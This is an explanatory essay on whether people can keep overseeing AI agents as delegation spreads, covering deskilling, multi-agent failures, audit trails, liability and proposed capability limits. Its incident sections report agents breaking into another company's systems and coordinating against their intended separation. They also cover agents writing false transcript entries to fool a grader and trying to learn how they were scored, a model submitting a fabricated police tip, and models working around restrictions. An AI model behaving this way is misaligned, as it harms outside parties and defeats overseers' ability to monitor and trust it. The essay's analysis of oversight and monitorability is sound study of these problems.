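Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for individual overseers. The buyer could write down her own choice of supplier before seeing the agent's, so that its suggestion doesn't anchor her judgement. She could regularly do some purchasing without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. The firm could ensure that whoever approves an order gains nothing from approving it, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve.

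Some of these practices take up much of the time that delegation saves. If the buyer has to choose a supplier herself before every approval, she does both the old job and the new one. Bainbridge described an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer only added work. The firm could limit the practice to expensive orders and a random sample of the others.

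The firm could also plant known errors among the agent's orders to see whether the buyer catches them. Twenty planted errors would give only a rough estimate, since a buyer who catches 12 of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Planting errors would also make them more frequent, which should help her stay alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. But some loss of trust might be an advantage if people trust the agent too readily.

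Tests of such remedies have had modest results. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when an AI model gave them wrong advice. The trial did not compare them with untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent a loss of skill, but that experiments had not yet shown people learning more with them than without AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that people learned more in an AI environment designed for learning than with an ordinary assistant, but the results were too uncertain to establish that they learned more than with an AI told to act as a teacher.

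Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI, so a company that sells such a system could lose customers to a competitor with an easier product. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because operators would rarely have to step in. A manager whose AI agent has not made a serious mistake in three years will find that investment hard to justify.

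## As AI systems multiply, can their actions still be traced and explained?

An overseer who is out of practice can still find out what an agent did if the agent left good records. If a pump maker's agent orders the wrong alloy, the company can look up what the agent read, which suppliers it compared and what it sent to the mill. This is fairly easy when one agent handled the order, but harder when dozens contributed and some are run by other firms.

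### How one agent becomes many

Because agents are cheap to copy, a firm with a backlog on Monday morning can start ten more and stop them at noon. An agent with a large task can also split it into parts and start other agents to work on them.

Agents at one firm also create work for other organisations. Suppose the pump maker's buyer used to send out 60 quote requests a week, asking three suppliers about each of 20 orders. An agent can ask 40 suppliers about each order at almost no extra cost, which brings the total to 800. The suppliers' sales clerks can't answer 13 times as many enquiries by hand, especially when most won't lead to a sale, so the suppliers install agents to answer them. Customers' agents start asking the pump maker for test certificates, and an inspector who receives ten times as many certificates needs software to read them. Organisations can therefore feel pressure to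 delegate just because they deal with the pump maker, even if they don't compete with it.

If one purchasing agent starts five others, and each of those starts five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. A group of n agents contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so up to 465 pairs might interact. One more round of delegation would bring the total to 156 agents, about five times as many, and 12,090 pairs, 26 times as many.

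The real number of interactions may be much lower. If each agent exchanges messages only with the agent that started it and the agents it started, 31 agents have 30 connections, and an auditor can follow an instruction from top to bottom. But agents that share a folder, a budget or a supplier's stock can affect one another without exchanging messages. If one agent spends the last €5,000 of the month's budget, another may choose a cheaper seal, and neither agent's record will include the other.

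### Responsibility along a delegation chain

Suppose the pump maker's manager tells the purchasing agent that some motors must arrive on Friday, before the factory closes at noon for a holiday. The purchasing agent tells a freight agent to deliver them on Friday. The freight agent asks a booking agent for the cheapest lorry, which arrives at six in the evening, after the gate has been locked. The freight and booking agents did what they were asked, but the purchasing agent had left out the closing time.

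Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from research on human organisations to explain such failures. One is the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought. The other is the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience that makes communication difficult. A senior person may leave out a detail because they overestimate what a junior person knows, and the junior person may not dare to question an odd request. AI agents could have both problems. They may misjudge what another agent knows, and their training to be agreeable and follow instructions may make them reluctant to object.

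The proposed remedy is "cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. In the example, the booking agent would ask whether anybody will be at the factory on Friday evening. But friction uses up some of the time that delegation saves. If each of the 30 agents below the first asked the manager one question per order, answering them would take her longer than placing the order herself. Agents would mostly have to ask one another, and ask a person only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

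The same paper's definition of delegation includes authority, accountability and clarity of intent, which suggests what a firm should record at each handover. The pump maker would need the exact instruction and its purpose, the spending limit and other powers given with it, the name of the person or firm responsible for the receiving agent, and the result that the delegating agent accepted. These records would show that the closing time was lost between the purchasing agent and the freight agent. With only the final booking, the pump maker would probably blame the haulier.

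### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can fail even if every instruction arrives intact. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

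Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings.

In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and about 5 points or less for the remaining two.

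The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. So a firm can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had an AI model read every agent's transcript. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. Some agents left the problem to another agent or explained it away. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders who fail to help because others are present.

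Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams in the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the complete program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to explain most of the gap in that task. It explained less in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

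This kind of failure is hard to trace because a log records only what agents did. If the cause is a test that nobody ran, all eight coders can leave flawless records of their own parts, and an auditor can find the cause only by knowing that somebody should have run the test.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. This brought the teams close to the level of single agents in almost every case, while group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. This arrangement would also help an auditor identify which agent should have run the missing test.

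Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams using an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single agents did, but the gap was smaller for most newer models. The study covered only Claude models, and the two programming tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals. The pump maker's agents may face no such conflict when they order boxes, so dividing the work may do little harm.

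### Agents that work for different people

The pump maker can put one agent in charge of its own team, but the mill, the haulier and the customer control their own agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a scarce resource. They ran five AI models through 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

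The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had to give up an appointment.

| What the users shared | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
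| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In 80 percent of the cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the team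 missed the deadline, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end.

The group orders show how a complete message log could mislead an auditor. In at least 94 percent of the teams' completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the request reached that agent before it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. An auditor who saw only that the message was sent would conclude that the agent had ignored the user.

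Agents' messages to each other can also be false. An AI judge found that more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for, though the researchers did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones. If the haulier's agent writes that the pump maker's manager has approved a late delivery, the message is weak evidence that she did.

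The teams' poor results were avoidable. In the clinic, three clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's. One was to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller. But the fixes were specific to each setting and required somebody who controlled every agent's instructions or the shared platform. When agents work for different companies, such as a pump maker, a mill and a haulier, there may be nobody with that control.

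### The flash crash

The flash crash of 2010 involved trading programs with many different owners. On the afternoon of 6 May, American share indices already down about 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Nearly five months later, the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

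According to the regulators, a mutual fund group had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of large companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program tried to sell the equivalent of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the volume tripled, it would try to sell 5,400, even if the same contracts were going back and forth.

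In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices steadied. Meanwhile, many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares, and some shares sold for as little as one cent.

On this account, the selling program and the high-speed traders all followed their rules, and the crash came from how those rules interacted. An engineer who examined any one program would have found no malfunction.

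Each exchange had detailed records of only its own orders and trades. Investigators had to combine data from many markets and interview traders to learn why their firms had withdrawn. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges to build a single audit trail covering them all.

The records did not settle what caused the crash. The futures exchange disputed that the mutual fund's sale was responsible. In 2015, American prosecutors accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. The official account had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers still disagree about how much difference he made. To measure his effect, they would need to know what hundreds of other programs would have done without his orders.

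### Six days with the records of 1,200 agents

Investigators had more detailed records of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because many of the agents had written down their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published about six weeks after the attack ended, is based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

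The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 70 working years to read them all.

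The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to follow and check. One agent omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that the behaviour it was describing was malicious and deceptive.

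The model that did the analysis had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. They thought that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

The investigation still established the order of events and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their work was being scored. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their task. The investigation also uncovered a delegation chain that nobody at OpenAI had set up. One agent made itself a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of theirs on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

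Other questions remained open. The transcripts covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board, and the agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere. The researchers did not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same time on 12 July. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months.

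At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, also contained false entries in which an agent disguised what it was doing. The disguises were meant to fool an automated grader. The known cases were small and obvious tests, but better disguises would have been harder to find. The flash crash investigators lacked some records, but they could assume that trading programs had not rewritten their own records.

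### A false tip to the police

The Philadelphia case was much simpler but took longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of thinking up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing somebody who matched the description near the scene, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

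The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay arose because nobody had looked at the right records, though Anthropic had a transcript and the police had the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip two days after the company notified the police, along with cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server and worked around restrictions on data. The company called the real-world impact minimal. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*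 (2026), most of the cases came to light in a review of old transcripts that began in July and was still going on. Rijo adds that the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how common such behaviour is.

The gap in the instructions explains why the model was free to submit a form, but not why it invented a sighting. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, since there was no rule against submitting forms for the model to work around.

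For the pump maker, the equivalent might be an agent that sends a customer a false safety statement. If the customer's spam filter catches it, neither firm may ever find out. Otherwise, the customer may rely on the statement for months before anyone at the pump maker opens the log.

### If the reasoning no longer shows

The researchers at OpenAI could work out what the agents were trying to do because the agents had written out their reasoning. Many AI models work through a problem in words before they act, and researchers call this text the "chain of thought". Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from this reasoning and the system's actions.

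Agents' written reasoning can be misleading about why they acted, but it was very useful in the Hugging Face case. The agents that disguised their actions did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. The researchers were not sure why. One explanation they offered is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility that a grader would read it. If that is right, a developer that began to reward or penalise the reasoning might teach its models to disguise it as well.

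One investigator of the attack wrote, in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, that such incidents are difficult to understand and that this looks likely to get harder. For instance, later models would be harder to monitor if they did more of their thinking without writing it down. Investigators might then be able to list every action 1,200 agents took without knowing what the agents were trying to do.

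### What software makes easier

People's decisions are often hard to trace too. If the pump maker's buyer chose a supplier over lunch eight months ago, the firm may have only an invoice and her memory, and she has a reason to remember her choice as a good one. An agent's log can contain every quote it compared, document it opened and message it sent.

The record of an AI system's actions contains the details needed to explain them only if somebody designed the system to keep those details. Mitchell and colleagues note that the details of an agent's work are spread across components that can change or disappear. They add that apparently simple questions, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

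A firm can sometimes answer such questions by running the agent again. In the case of the 4,000 seals, the log did not show why the agent chose the supplier with the lapsed certificate. Suppose the firm restores the information the agent had and repeats the decision 100 times, and the agent picks the same supplier 80 times. When the firm raises that supplier's price to match the others, the agent picks it only 12 times. When the firm instead puts a clear warning about the certificate at the top of the file, the agent still picks that supplier 79 times. The choice therefore depended mainly on the price and hardly at all on the certificate.

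Rerunning an agent's decision 100 times with different inputs shows the firm what would have changed the agent's choice. That is part of understanding a decision, even though the model's inner workings remain as opaque as before. The firm can't test a human buyer this way, because the buyer would remember the earlier runs.

Paliskara and colleagues used reruns in this way to investigate the group orders. They repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the special request. The teams honoured it in 46 percent of repeats with no changes, and in 73 percent when the platform blocked agents from ordering until they had read all their messages. The comparison supports the idea that agents had been ordering too early. Luck also played a large part, since nearly half of the failed runs succeeded when repeated unchanged.

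Reruns get harder as more agents are involved. The firm needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It also needs the other agents to behave as they did before, but a supplier's agent may no longer offer the same price. Rerunning large groups also takes a lot of computation. Running an Opus 5 team once through each of the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

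AI can also read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken a person more than 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

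The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and a reviewer that resembles the system it checks may share its blind spots. The firm could test the search by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

Software can also act on a record while the agent is still working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar program could have stopped the police tip on 18 July if someone had thought to have it monitor for forms on police websites.

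Keeping records is cheap compared with studying them, so competition is more likely to make firms cut investigation than storage. The pump maker might pay for a thorough inquiry into a €3 million order for the wrong alloy, but it would not spend €10,000 to find out why an €8,000 order went wrong. Small failures could then go unexplained for years, even if the same flaw caused many of them and the logs contained everything needed to find it.

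Each firm also holds only some of the relevant records. The pump maker can search its own agents' logs and rerun their decisions, but it can't do the same with the agents of the mill or the haulier. Those firms may have deleted their logs, or may refuse to share them because they reveal prices, customers or mistakes. American regulators could demand trading records from every exchange after the flash crash, but a pump maker trying to find out why its motors arrived at a locked gate can only ask the other firms for their logs.

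## Can law, liability or agreement change what competition rewards?

Besides demanding a firm's records, governments can make it pay for the harm those records reveal. In the check-in game, each board gains 2 by ending its meetings with the company's AI chief executive, whatever its rival does. Suppose the law makes companies pay for harm their AI systems do to others, and a company that drops its check-ins pays 3 on average.

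| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker keeps check-ins** | Pump maker 10, rival 10 | Pump maker 4, rival 9 |
| **Pump maker drops check-ins** | Pump maker 9, rival 4 | Pump maker 3, rival 3 |

The pump maker now does better by keeping its check-ins, whatever the rival does. It gets 10 instead of 9 if the rival keeps its own, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival drops them. The rival faces the same choice, so both companies keep their check-ins, each gets 10, and neither pays the charge. They don't have to trust each other or strike a deal. Any expected charge above 2 would have the same effect.

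The charge works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the firm and can collect the money. Suppose a firm without check-ins does 6 units of harm to others. If victims notice half of it and can show who caused it, the firm pays 3. If they can do this for only a quarter of the harm, the firm pays 1.5, and dropping the check-ins is again the better choice for the firm, by 10.5 to 10. Courts could bring the payment back to 3 by doubling the damages.

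Higher damages don't help if the firm can't pay them. Suppose one unit is €1 million, and without check-ins the pump maker runs a 1 percent risk of causing a €300 million flood. The expected harm is €3 million, but a firm worth €50 million can lose at most €50 million, so it expects to pay only €500,000. It would drop its check-ins and, if the flood came, go bankrupt.

### Duties of human oversight

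The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties before any harm occurs. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible while the system is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

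If the pump maker uses AI to screen job applicants, Article 14 covers the system, because the Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses. The list doesn't include buying steel, writing software or trading shares, which leaves much of the delegation that competition encourages outside Article 14.

The duty doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but earlier that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

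Critics doubt that people can do what Article 14 expects of them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a draft of the law, points out that many AI systems produce too many outputs for people to check each one. Overseers would have to rely on samples, which tend to miss rare harms. Even when they spot a problem, they may react too slowly to prevent the damage. The paper concludes that human oversight helps only with faults that keep recurring, and only if somebody notices the pattern.

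The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns, as Bainbridge did, that overseers lose their skill for lack of practice. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated aid failed, even though they had the information to catch the problem. A law that guarantees a person the power to intervene cannot guarantee that they can still tell when to use it. EU data-protection rules already require that human review of some automated decisions be meaningful, but the review is only "compliance theatre" if the reviewer has lost the necessary skill.

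These objections are strongest against a rule that a person must approve every decision, which Article 14 doesn't require. A firm could meet much of the duty with the milder controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as an automatic circuit breaker, which would also address slow human reactions. To counter the loss of skill, the World Economic Forum's article proposes that the law require overseers to show they can override the system and to practice regularly without it. An inspector could plant known errors among the pump maker's job applications and count how many its recruiters catch.

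Without such a test, faking the duty costs much less than fulfilling it. If 5,000 people apply for jobs at the pump maker in a year, reviewing each application for ten minutes takes about 830 hours, while clicking "approve" after five seconds on each takes about seven hours. Both leave the same record of 5,000 human reviews, so a firm that does the work properly pays for about 820 more hours of work than a careless rival.

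Under the EU's AI Act, location matters less for developers than for the firms that use their systems. The Act covers any developer that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a European developer doesn't lose its home market to a foreign competitor with looser standards. But an American pump maker that uses AI to screen job applicants in Ohio has no duties under the Act for that screening, and can still sell its pumps in Europe.

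### The European Commission and AI developers

The Commission can already enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which most AI agents run on. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

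The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such testing. If they are right, the Act covers the agent the pump maker buys but not the more powerful one its developer is still testing.

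A large fine can be too small to change a company's decision. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. If it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of paying that, the expected cost is €120 million, and it might earn more by releasing a model a month before its rivals. The power to restrict a model's sale is probably the greater threat, because the loss grows with the size of the market.

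### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on liability instead of human oversight. They argue that liability gives firms a reason to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach.

American lawmakers have drafted several bills that move in this direction. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Without the word "unintended", a developer could argue that it never told the agent to do what it did. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Another draft, the CLAIM Act,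 would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Nicholas Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these drafts is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills make the developer liable, but the boards in the check-in game are the developer's customers. If the developer pays for every flood, the pump maker still gets 12 by dropping its check-ins while its rival keeps them. The law would influence the pump maker only through the developer, which might raise its prices, block risky actions that no person has approved, or write regular check-ins into its contracts. That could work well for a flaw in the model, which the developer can fix once for every customer, but it would work badly for a mistake that only the pump maker could have foreseen, such as using a seal that can't withstand one customer's chemicals. Kretschmer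 and colleagues therefore want to divide liability between developers and users according to where the harm comes from.

Liability can also discourage firms from keeping records. If the agent's log is the only proof that the pump maker ignored a warning, the pump maker is safer without it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counters this by letting courts presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. It also makes importers liable for goods from outside the EU, so a foreign manufacturer can't avoid the cost by having no European offices. But it doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the owner of a flooded factory would have to rely on other laws.

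California is testing how far existing law reaches. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, which supports the state's argument.

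This is an unusually easy case for liability. People noticed the attack, detailed records tied it to OpenAI, and the company is rich. OpenAI also built and ran the agents itself, so no customer shares the blame. A court would find it much harder to assign liability if motors arrived at a locked gate after agents from four companies had handled the order and two of those companies had deleted their logs.

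Congress could also limit what states can do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act and the two other main bills under consideration in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

Under heavy liability, a firm that pays for all the harm its AI agents do but receives only part of the benefit may delegate less than would be best for everyone. Liability is still more flexible than a duty of oversight. If AI systems become as well aligned as Christiano hopes, they will do little harm, so firms will expect to pay little in damages and their boards can safely stop overseeing the systems.

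### What insurers can add

Insurance could cover damage that a firm is too small to pay for, which is why governments already require drivers to carry it. Insurance could also make carelessness expensive before any accident happens. If an insurer charges companies without check-ins 3 more, the pump maker faces the same choice as in the table above, but with a bill every year instead of a lawsuit once in a century.

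This depends on whether the insurer can tell the two companies apart. If it can't, it might charge both 1.5. If its rival keeps its check-ins, the pump maker would then get 8.5 by keeping its own and 10.5 by dropping them, so the original gain of 2 returns. Insurers would have to inspect how firms oversee their agents, and would have the same difficulty with token reviews as a government inspector.

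Some insurers have started to cover AI risks, while others have sought to exclude them. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through a product developed by the start-up Armilla. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims linked to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

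One reason for caution is that many firms rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a €1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about €100 million a year and rarely much more. If instead a single flaw affects every customer at once, on average once in 100 years, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer must pay €10 billion in one year.

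An insurance exclusion leaves a firm to pay for its own agents' mistakes. This gives a firm with plenty of money more reason to be careful, but a firm with little money has no more reason than before, and its victims may get nothing.

### Agreeing on a limit

Developers of the most advanced AI face a similar game, where the equivalent of dropping check-ins is building more powerful models before anyone can monitor them properly. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused some of its work.

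On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this point they agree with those who think losing understanding is dangerous in itself.

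In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Their view has changed since then.

A common limit would be the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's account never reach. A lab that pauses alone gets a payoff of 4 while its rival gets 12. OpenAI said its own pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If each lab promises to hold back only as long as the others do, no lab can stay ahead by breaking its promise. Realistically, either they all hold back and each gets 10, or none does and each gets 6.

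For this to work, each lab has to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. Critch also warned that antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to bargain. Pachocki's version may reduce that difficulty because each lab would adopt the limit on its own, but a lab can also abandon a limit it adopted that way.

### What would the limit measure?

Pachocki proposed a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, to stay in place until people reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading its chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set value.

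Even honest labs could have trouble comparing their scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one sixteenth. One treats the word as two tokens, each with a probability of a quarter, and scores 4. The other treats it as four tokens, each with a probability of one half, and scores 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's, since Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring both models per word would remove this distortion.

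Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought this one inadequate as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing things like solving problems and writing code.

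Because of this omission, a limit on perplexity could stop a weaker model before a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 scored 149 on a broad measure of ability that Kaplan used, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. But GPT-4.5 predicted text better, so the limit would have stopped it first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3 predicted text about as well as the older GPT-4o, which scored only 127, and that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

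A limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment, and reports evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. All the labs could keep to the limit and still build systems that nobody can monitor. That may be worse than no agreement if governments and the public believe the labs have slowed down.

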